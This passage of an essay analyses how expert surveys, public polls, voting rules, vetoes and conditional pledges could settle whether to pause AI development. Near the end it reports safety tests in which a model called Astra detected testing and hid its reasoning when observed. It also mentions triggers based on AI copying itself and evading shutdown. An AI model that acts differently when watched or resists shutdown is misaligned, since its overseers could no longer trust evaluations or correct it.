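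Whether a method that uses experts' predictions of each other's views would work depends on why those predictions are wrong. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' views. It analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of its target population. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. The people who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

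In the Philadelphia example, the predictions are wrong because some people know a fact that others don't. The language researchers' predictions may have been wrong only because they had heard more from enthusiasts for scaling than from sceptics. The method doesn't distinguish between these cases. It would have selected the sceptics' view because more people held it than expected, but the progress that Todd describes has made the enthusiasts' view look much better than it did in 2022.

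Publicity could distort a vote on pausing in the same way. After the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026, experts may overestimate how many colleagues want one. Continuing would then look surprisingly popular, whether or not it was the better choice. Experts could also game the method by predicting little support for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

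## Whose opinion should count

Every voting rule and average discussed so far needs a list of people whose answers count. Whoever draws up the list can change the result without changing the rule, because the groups with a claim to be included disagree a good deal.

### One survey, two averages

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for three of the statements. The last column weights the three groups equally.

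| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All respondents | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 | 2.80 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 2.31 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 | 4.12 |

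The respondents as a whole lean slightly towards agreeing that the risks are overstated, but they lean towards disagreeing when the groups are weighted equally. Neither average is obviously correct. The ordinary average depends on how many people from each group Field happened to reach, and about two-thirds of them were academics. Equal weighting gives one safety researcher as much influence as seven academics. If academics and industry respondents are weighted in proportion to their numbers, the average moves from agreement to disagreement once safety researchers get about 19% of the total weight, twice their share of the sample.

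These figures are fragile because they depend on so few safety researchers. That group made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. All the group's averages are whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), so perhaps only seven of them rated the statements. If one of those seven had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the equally weighted average would have been 2.99. That statement is also the only one of the nine on which the weighting moves the average across the midpoint. All three groups lean the same way on whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

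Field also asked when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

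The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn off any system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they are more likely to work in safety research. The number of safety researchers an organiser puts on a panel therefore partly determines which view of AI prevails there.

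### Tests for joining the panel

Most surveys of AI experts use publications as a test of technical knowledge, but their organizers still have to choose which publications count. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that Grace and colleagues had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. A researcher who studies how AI affects people may know less than other researchers about training a large model but more about what happens after its release, and both kinds of knowledge bear on whether to pause.

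Technical researchers may also know little about safety research. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. Requiring this much knowledge for a panel would leave about 23 of the 111 respondents.

Such a panel would probably be more worried than the full sample. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

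The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, unlike most philosophers, but few atheists would conclude from this that they need to read more philosophy of religion.

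Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, three of which warned about dangers from technology. Respondents' opinions hardly moved, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment didn't test the effect of months of study.

A test of safety vocabulary favours people who are worried about AI. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a test of that subject favours sceptics a little. Asking candidates to explain the other side's best arguments might be fairer. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration could do this, but they still disagreed.

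A record of accurate forecasts is harder to dismiss as a sign of allegiance to one side. But selecting people by that record would favour superforecasters, whose median estimate of extinction risk was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

Independence from the AI industry is another possible requirement. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Their survey contains a small sign of self-interest. According to Tech Brew, 25% of respondents in the AI industry thought that companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics' views were close to the public's.

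Excluding industry employees would not necessarily make a panel more cautious. It would remove Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In Field's survey, people in industry disagreed more strongly than academics, and slightly more strongly than safety researchers, with the claim that safety work wastes time. Other experts have interests too. A safety researcher's funding depends on people believing that AI is dangerous, and many academics hope that AI companies will hire their students.

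Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as the results of unpublished tests. Courts let interested parties testify but keep them off the jury. A panel could likewise hear from these employees and from campaigners without giving either group a vote.

### People who select themselves

Even a fair test of knowledge can't correct for how people chose their jobs. Suppose 1,000 people with the same training start careers in AI, and half of them are seriously worried about a catastrophe. If 20% of the worried people and 2% of the others choose safety research, 91% of the 110 safety researchers will be worried, compared with 45% of the other 890 people. This gap comes entirely from career choices, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the safety researchers have discovered something their colleagues haven't.

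Optimists select themselves in the same way. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a good reason to help build it, and someone who expects it to kill people has a good reason to turn down the job or leave. So the worry of safety researchers and the confidence of developers are both weaker evidence than they seem, though they are still evidence because people can change their minds in either job. A research team could measure how often this happens by asking students the same questions before they specialise and again several years later.

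People also select themselves by deciding whether to answer a survey. Field reports a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% for Grace and colleagues and 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues. A low response rate biases a result only if people's willingness to answer is related to their opinions, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether it is.

Even a modest link between researchers' views and their likelihood of answering a survey can distort the result. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents wanted slower progress. If researchers who want slower progress were one and a half times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share of the field would be about 26%. If they were two-thirds as likely to answer, it would be about 45%. Sending more invitations would not narrow this range, because the usual margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. The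 money would be better spent following up a small random sample of nonrespondents with phone calls and larger payments, to see whether their answers differ.

Organisers can get a much higher response rate by choosing people individually. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, invited 92 leading experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to take part in its *New Survey*, and 51 (55%) replied. But a high response rate only shows that the replies represent the people invited. Another organiser might have invited different people and found a different consensus.

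We don't know how many people decide not to sign an open letter. O'Donovan and colleagues counted 165,226 authors of recent AI papers. The 1,224 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" would come to less than 1% of that number, even if every signatory were on the list. Most of these authors don't work at the companies whose employees the letter was for, so we can't conclude that the other 99% disagree with it.

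### Asking the public instead

If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, the public's opinion on a pause has to count. In 2023, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, found that 72% of US voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Later that year, Grace and colleagues found that slightly more researchers favored faster progress than slower progress. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the poll showed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

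Recent polls still show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* dates to 24–28 September 2026, 64% held this view, while 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, from February. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", and its shares for the right pace and too slow were lower than AP-NORC's, so those who think AI is moving too fast seem fairly settled in that view.

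Fewer people want a pause. Between those two polls, on 13–15 September, Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. A pause would therefore have won a plurality in all six countries. If it had needed more than half of everyone polled, it would have passed only in the United Kingdom, where the amount above half was within the margin of error.

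The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans favored a pause, 31% favored continuing, and 22% didn't know. In the same month, 64% told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, so it seems that quite a few Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop.

Each option in the Politico poll also came with a reason. Digi24 describes a choice between pausing to reduce risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing to gain significant benefits. No option quite fit a respondent who thinks today's AI is both dangerous and not very good. The poll also ran while warnings from AI company employees were in the headlines.

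### How the wording moves the public

Support for a pause can depend more on the alternatives than on how the pause is worded. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. The standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, which makes them the Condorcet winner among the three. Campaigners could claim that voters want a pause or that they reject one, depending on which of the ban's two results they knew.

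The standards probably won partly because they were described as preventing AI from making biological weapons or evading human control. Few people would vote against that if they believed it would work. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This sounds much like the ban that only 21% preferred to standards, although the ban would start at a lower level of capability.

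People may also support several policies when they don't have to choose between them. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. More than a third must have supported both, although nobody can carry out both at once.

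A more balanced question lowers support for a pause but doesn't eliminate it. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities reworded a YouGov question about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version put the number at over 1,000. It also mentioned that others disagreed. Support was 51%, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions, and opposition was 25%, compared with 19–23%.

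Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that used random samples and found more people negative about AI than positive in all of them. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser excluded polls that use opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be very biased. In one such poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey used such volunteers, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the large swing in answers between its questions.

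Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, predicts that the public's fears will ease as people gain experience with AI. He told Politico that its poll fits the usual pattern of panics about technology, in which people fear future harms but see few present ones. He also pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. So far, though, Americans have grown more worried as AI use has spread. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

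O'Donovan and colleagues suggest another reason why researchers and the public differ. They compared their respondents with an earlier survey of the UK public and found that the two groups largely agreed about AI's harms, with disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three for both. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. In the simple model of the pause threshold, *b*/(*b* + *L*), people who expect a smaller benefit *b* have a lower threshold, so they should be more willing to pause even if they agree with researchers about the size of the risk and the loss from a catastrophe.

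### A vote cannot settle who votes

The public doesn't agree on who should oversee AI. In December 2025, about eight in ten US voters favoured developing it carefully, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. When asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

A clear majority would not have solved the problem either, because the choice of electorate has to rest on a principle rather than a vote. Suppose AI researchers vote by a large majority that only AI researchers should decide about a pause, and the public votes by a large majority that everyone should. Each group has approved its own electorate, and a third vote to choose between them would need an electorate too. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that democratic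 theory had largely ignored the question of who makes up "the people". Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that it makes no sense for a vote to decide who can take part in that same vote.

The best-known proposal is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin pointed out that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, which depends on who votes. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most important matters means nearly everyone in the world.

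For AI, this conclusion is less strange than it sounds. If the United States lets its companies continue and the result is a catastrophe, people in Kenya will die too, and if it stops them, Kenyans may wait longer for new medicines. Neither group of experts nor any national electorate can claim that the decision concerns only them.

Being affected by a decision doesn't always give a person a right to vote on it, though. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. An AI company might say the same about its research. The comparison fails if the research could kill people, because the suitors have no right to marry her but everyone has a right not to be killed. It is a better argument against giving a vote to people who would merely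 have to wait for AI's benefits.

Under a rival principle, only people whom a decision would legally bind get a vote. Americans would vote on a pause under US law, and the people of every signatory country would vote on a pause under a treaty. This keeps the electorate manageable, but it gives outsiders no say when a country decides to continue, which may be when they are most at risk.

The all-affected principle also covers people who can't vote. Baum notes that about a quarter of people alive today are under 15. Their parents may look after their interests, but people generally care less about future generations than about themselves, so future generations will count only if someone speaks for them from the start. The Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, and future people could vastly outnumber those alive now.

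Trustees could vote on behalf of future people, but if votes were weighted by the number of people represented, a handful of trustees would outvote everyone alive. The trustees would also have to decide whether preventing people from existing harms them. If it does, extinction is by far the worst outcome for future people. If it doesn't, extinction would harm only the present generations, and the trustees would care mainly about how well life goes if humanity survives. Giving future people seats would therefore bring a dispute about values into the choice of electorate.

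### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

Some philosophers would give more power to people who know more, an arrangement called epistocracy. Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm and ignore the one person who can navigate. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues from the right to a competent jury. Enforcing a verdict on a defendant would be unjust if the jurors ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. Elections also impose decisions on people by force, and the stakes are often higher, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be subject to incompetent voters.

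The argument seems strong when applied to AI. The stakes are very high, and few voters could explain how developers train a model. If most voters are wrong about whether a pause would reduce the risk, everyone will suffer from their mistake.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule. He accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know those answers better than others. But he thinks authority over other people must be justified in terms that every reasonable point of view can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. An equal vote doesn't require ranking people by wisdom, so Estlund treats it as the default.

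Estlund also warns that a group of experts may have biases that cancel out the advantage of its knowledge. Of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81% were men and 71% had doctorates. An organiser can give women's answers more weight, but can't correct for a bias that nobody has noticed.

Brennan has suggested estimating statistically how the public would vote if it were better informed. Pollsters would ask people about their views, test their knowledge, and calculate what people of each background would want if they all had high scores. Applied to Field's survey, this method would treat the gap between 15% and 41% on turning off AI as an effect of knowledge. But if the gap exists because people who already worry about AI read more safety research, the method would wrongly count their worry as what everyone would think if informed.

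Estlund's argument is more convincing in the case of AI, because the tests for joining a panel show how much reasonable people can disagree about what makes someone an expert on pausing. But his reply doesn't require a referendum. Voters can elect a legislature that hands some questions to experts, and they can take the power back if they dislike the results. The experts then get their authority from the public rather than from their knowledge.

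### Facts from experts, values from the public

The most common proposal for dividing the work is that experts supply the facts and the public the values. A random sample of citizens might decide, after some discussion, that the benefits of AI would justify at most a 2% risk of catastrophe. If experts then estimated the risk at 5% with continued development and 1% with a pause, the government would have a reason to pause without asking the experts whether they wanted one.

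Current polls don't supply the public's half of this. They ask for a verdict, which mixes people's values with their guesses about the risk.

Americans seem to want policy debates about AI to consider both science and the public's values. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they thought 57% of the focus should be on science and 42% on the public's values.

Many philosophers deny that factual judgments can be separated neatly from value judgments. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence is never conclusive. They have to decide when it is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A safety tester who declares a model safe has decided how much doubt is tolerable. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability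 and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

Jeffrey's reply works well enough when everyone agrees on which outcome the probability refers to, but questions about AI often already contain value judgments. A survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, for instance, put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses in the same category before any expert had given an estimate. Someone who thinks the deaths are far worse can't use the resulting probabilities without knowing how much of each one comes from deaths.

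The public's value judgments also depend on factual beliefs, because how much a person values safe AI depends on what they think it will do and who will benefit. The 36% of the UK public who expected no positive impact may be wrong about the technology, or they may be right about their own prospects, since a large majority of the researchers also worried that some people would benefit more than others. An expert can correct a mistake about what AI can do, but has no special authority on whether benefits that go mostly to other people are worth the risk.

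The public would therefore have to take part before the experts give their estimates. Citizens could say which outcomes they consider catastrophes, and experts could estimate each one separately, so that nobody has to adopt one research team's view of how many dollars a life is worth.

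## What follows when experts stay divided

Even a well-chosen panel that answers well-defined questions may stay divided. If no option gets enough support, the default takes effect.

### How a two-thirds rule protects the default

Suppose 99 experts vote on whether to pause AI development. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or 66 votes, to change course favors whichever option is the default.

| Votes to pause | Two-thirds needed to pause | Simple majority | Two-thirds needed to continue |
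|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | continue | continue | continue |
| 34–49 | continue | continue | pause |
| 50–65 | continue | pause | pause |
| 66–99 | pause | pause | pause |

If 60 of 99 experts want a pause but pausing needs a two-thirds majority, development continues, as the other 39 wanted. If continuing needs two-thirds instead, 39 experts can impose a pause against the wishes of the other 60. The two rules lead to opposite outcomes whenever between 34 and 65 of the experts favour a pause.

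A panel could also require a two-thirds vote both to start a pause and to end one. A pause that began with 66 votes would then last until its support fell to 33. If the panel split almost evenly, the current policy would stay in place. But if a pause had an expiry date, like the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, development would resume unless somebody renewed the pause.

Neither default, continuing or pausing, keeps the world as it is. If development continues, AI systems will be more capable by the next vote, but a pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which the risk depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety work. In their model, if AI is already ahead when a pause starts, the risk persists until safety work catches up. Both sides can therefore claim to be defending the status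 quo, and neither claim determines which side should need a two-thirds majority.

### Who should have the burden of proof

People who want pausing to be the default usually argue that a country can resume development after a mistaken pause, but nobody can reverse extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the two errors for a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If a government wrongly halts, its country may lose economic, scientific, medical and military benefits and fall behind countries that don't comply.

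But some of the harms of delay are irreversible too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's pause would lead to 20 million deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller, though never zero.

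A pause may also be harder to reverse than it looks. Amodei opposes one partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a lost lead may be impossible to regain. Lifland proposes pausing at once, then negotiating an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. This plan depends on the United States keeping its lead through the negotiations.

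The two also differ over what should happen while nobody knows whether safe AI is possible. Amodei believes it is, and would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If the evidence remains unclear, Lifland's position therefore requires development to stop. Amodei's allows it to continue, although he wants it to slow down.

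In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan look for steps both sides could accept. They think the US government should prepare now for a possible slowdown, choosing policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This postpones the question of which side bears the burden of proof, which is sensible if better evidence is coming. But preparation alone doesn't slow AI development, and small delays may not achieve much either. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

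The quotas derived earlier assign the burden of proof precisely, based on how bad each mistake would be. But experts who disagree about that will also disagree about the quota.

### The unilateralist's curse

All these rules assume that the group acts together. At present, an AI lab can take a risky step without winning a vote among the other labs. Suppose five labs consider a step that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one lab takes the step is about 41%. With ten such labs, it is about 65%.

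Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased towards acting. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the most optimistic estimate, which determines whether anybody acts, tends to be too high. If the five labs instead took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve the step less than 1% of the time.

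The 41% figure holds only if the labs' errors are independent. If all five labs relied on the same misleading test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be only 10%. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, probably raise the chance, since a lab may profit from judging a step safe.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when a single refusal can block a good plan. If a worthwhile pause needs the consent of five governments, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to vetoes in the UN Security Council. Because AI development continues by default, both versions of the curse make continuing more likely, since one lab can take a dangerous step and one government can block a pause.

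Their first remedy is for everyone to share evidence and arguments. This won't always produce agreement, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

The second is for each lab to allow for the curse in its own decision. A lab's decision to act makes a difference only if every other lab has decided not to, so it should ask how good the step is likely to be if all the others think it is a bad idea. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the standard deviation of the errors in such estimates. Labs can do this without communicating, but they need people who reason about probabilities much better than most of us do.

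The third remedy is for members to defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree. They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how one would turn out. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

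A vote among those able to take the step has its own bias, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Some organisations can't take the step because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, a vote among the leading AI labs would leave out every researcher who refused to help build such a lab.

### When the minority is right

Deferring to the group can also overrule a minority that is right. Suppose the step is safe, but each of the five labs has an independent 60% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If each lab decides for itself, there is a 92% chance that at least one takes the step, whereas a majority vote would allow it only 32% of the time.

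Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history has many people like Ellsberg, that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding already discourage them, and that a norm of conformity would hold back progress even more.

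Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who did harm. They also argue that the unilateralist's curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm, because in the past it may have offset excessive deference to authority. Modern science rewards originality, so it may no longer need that correction.

The objection is strongest when the dissent is speech. An AI researcher who publishes a warning against colleagues' wishes gives other people something to evaluate, and a rule about training runs need not prevent that. The objection is weaker for a lab that wants to train a model other labs consider dangerous. If the lab is right, it loses time trying to persuade them, but if it is wrong and goes ahead, the harm may be irreversible.

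### Letting minorities block the worst options

A divided group might at least agree on what to rule out. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to derive a group's consent from its members' consent. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The result is a list of the options the group consents to, which may include every option or none, and somebody else later chooses from it.

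One proposal gives three reasons for excluding an option. The first is that too few people find it acceptable, so the organisers set an approval threshold, such as half the voters. The second is that it would harm a minority too much, so minorities get vetoes in proportion to their size. The third is that a clearly better option exists. For example, if everyone accepts one option, the group should not consent to another that somebody rejects.

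Under the proportional veto, a group of voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and

share of options they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the voters.

With five options, voters who all rank the same one last can block it if they make up more than 20% of the electorate, because they prefer the other 80% of the options to it. To block their two lowest-ranked options, they need to be more than 40% of the electorate.

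The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also had five options. In a group of 101 researchers matching its percentages, 35 want slower progress. They can block "much faster" if they all rank it last and find it unacceptable. The 39 who want faster progress can block "much slower" in the same way. Blocking a second speed would take 41 people, which neither group has, so the three middle speeds remain.

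This result depends on several assumptions, because the survey collected neither full rankings nor approvals. Preferences must be single-peaked, and the 27 researchers who like the current speed must accept both a somewhat slower and a somewhat faster one. If those 27 found "somewhat slower" unacceptable and ranked "somewhat faster" above it, they could join the 39 to block "somewhat slower". Dong and colleagues also assume that voters answer truthfully.

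The veto rules out the most drastic slowdown and the most drastic acceleration, but it doesn't settle the main dispute, because going somewhat slower, keeping the current speed and going somewhat faster all remain options. An approval threshold might narrow the list. If each side rejects both speeds on the other side, 62 researchers accept "somewhat slower" and 66 accept "somewhat faster". Both options pass a threshold of half, but neither reaches the 68 needed for two-thirds. A two-thirds threshold would therefore leave only the current speed, provided that enough people on both sides accept it.

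The third principle might have the same effect, but only if all 101 researchers accepted the current speed.

A veto without a threshold can also let through options that hardly anyone wants. When Dong and colleagues applied the proportional veto to nine sets of survey data from political elections, at least one candidate with less than half the voters' approval survived in each set. They therefore recommend a variant with stronger vetoes, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole electorate. Under this variant, at least half the voters must accept an option for it to survive.

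Suppose each side ranks the other side's two speeds last and rejects both. Under the stronger veto, people can block their fourth-ranked option if their number is more than 40% of the number who accept it. The 39 who want faster progress can therefore block "somewhat slower" as well, because 39 is 63% of the 62 who accept it. The 35 who want slower progress can block "somewhat faster", because 35 is 53% of the 66 who accept it. Again, only the current speed remains. If the 39 also rejected the current speed and ranked both faster speeds above it, they could block that too. The group would then consent to no speed, and the default would apply.

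The result also depends on how the survey divides the options, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the survey had split "much slower" into two options, making six. Under the ordinary proportional veto, blocking the two lowest-ranked options would then take 34 people instead of 41. The 35 researchers who want slower progress could block both faster speeds, while the 39 could block only the two slowest. "Somewhat slower" and the current speed would survive, so the list would no longer include a faster speed.

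### Pauses that depend on test results

Experts who disagree about whether to pause now may still agree on what should trigger a pause. For example, one might see a 5% chance, and another an 80% chance, that by 2028 an AI system will show in a test that it can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. Both might accept a rule that development pauses if that happens, since the first expects little disruption from the rule and the second expects it to apply soon.

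Such a rule makes experts' disagreement about the future matter less, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about what the test result would mean. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration expected such a result to leave most of their disagreement in place. Many experts would therefore still oppose the pause when a system passed the test. The agreement would have to bind them anyway, and they would have good reason to dispute the result.

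Experts also disagree about the type of trigger. Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them in his essay, according to Diario TI. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but expects that contested judgment calls will be hard to avoid given the current state of risk assessment.

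Shifting the dispute to what should trigger a pause can still make it easier to settle. If the only question is what score on a test should start a pause, the answers fall on a single scale and the panel can choose the median. But a real agreement must also specify which test to use, who runs it, how long the pause lasts and what ends it. When several of these questions are open at once, majority cycles can return.

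Tests may also give no clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule to pause if tests show danger would have allowed the release, but a rule to pause unless tests show safety would not have. Setting a trigger for a pause therefore includes deciding whether danger or safety must be proven, and experts who already disagreed about that will still disagree.

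### Pauses that depend on other people

Other conditions concern who else will stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two states that would rather pause together than race, but each fears the other will keep racing if it pauses alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop AI. Between always racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so a firm that expects its rival to hold back has reason to do the same. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

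The model assumes that both firms know how large the risk is. If their experts disagree, one firm may see a reason to hold back while the other sees only a reason to race. A conditional agreement removes the fear of stopping alone, but it gives no reason to stop to a firm that would rather race even if its rival stopped.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and thezvi agree that a pause by everyone would be better than a race, but they disagree about what to do without one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi defends calls for labs and their employees to stop building dangerous AI even if nobody else does. Alexander supports a global pause but worries that such calls would reduce the chance of a good outcome if no global pause happens.

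A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the same idea to individual employees. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each leading lab made the same promise. They could take leave or do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each lab, without naming the labs, and keep the signatories' names secret until the condition was met. The pledge would show how many people would risk their jobs for a slowdown, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked its signatories to support preparations for one.

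The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open, and the choice of *N* could determine whether a walkout happens. Suppose that at one lab 30 researchers would join a walkout of at least 20 people, another 40 would join one of at least 60, and another 50 would join one of at least 150. If *N* is 20, only the first 30 are guaranteed a large enough walkout, so 30 people sign and walk out. If *N* is 60, 70 people sign and walk out. If *N* is 100, the same 70 sign, but the pledge never takes effect. A higher *N* guarantees each signatory a larger walkout but makes the condition harder to meet.

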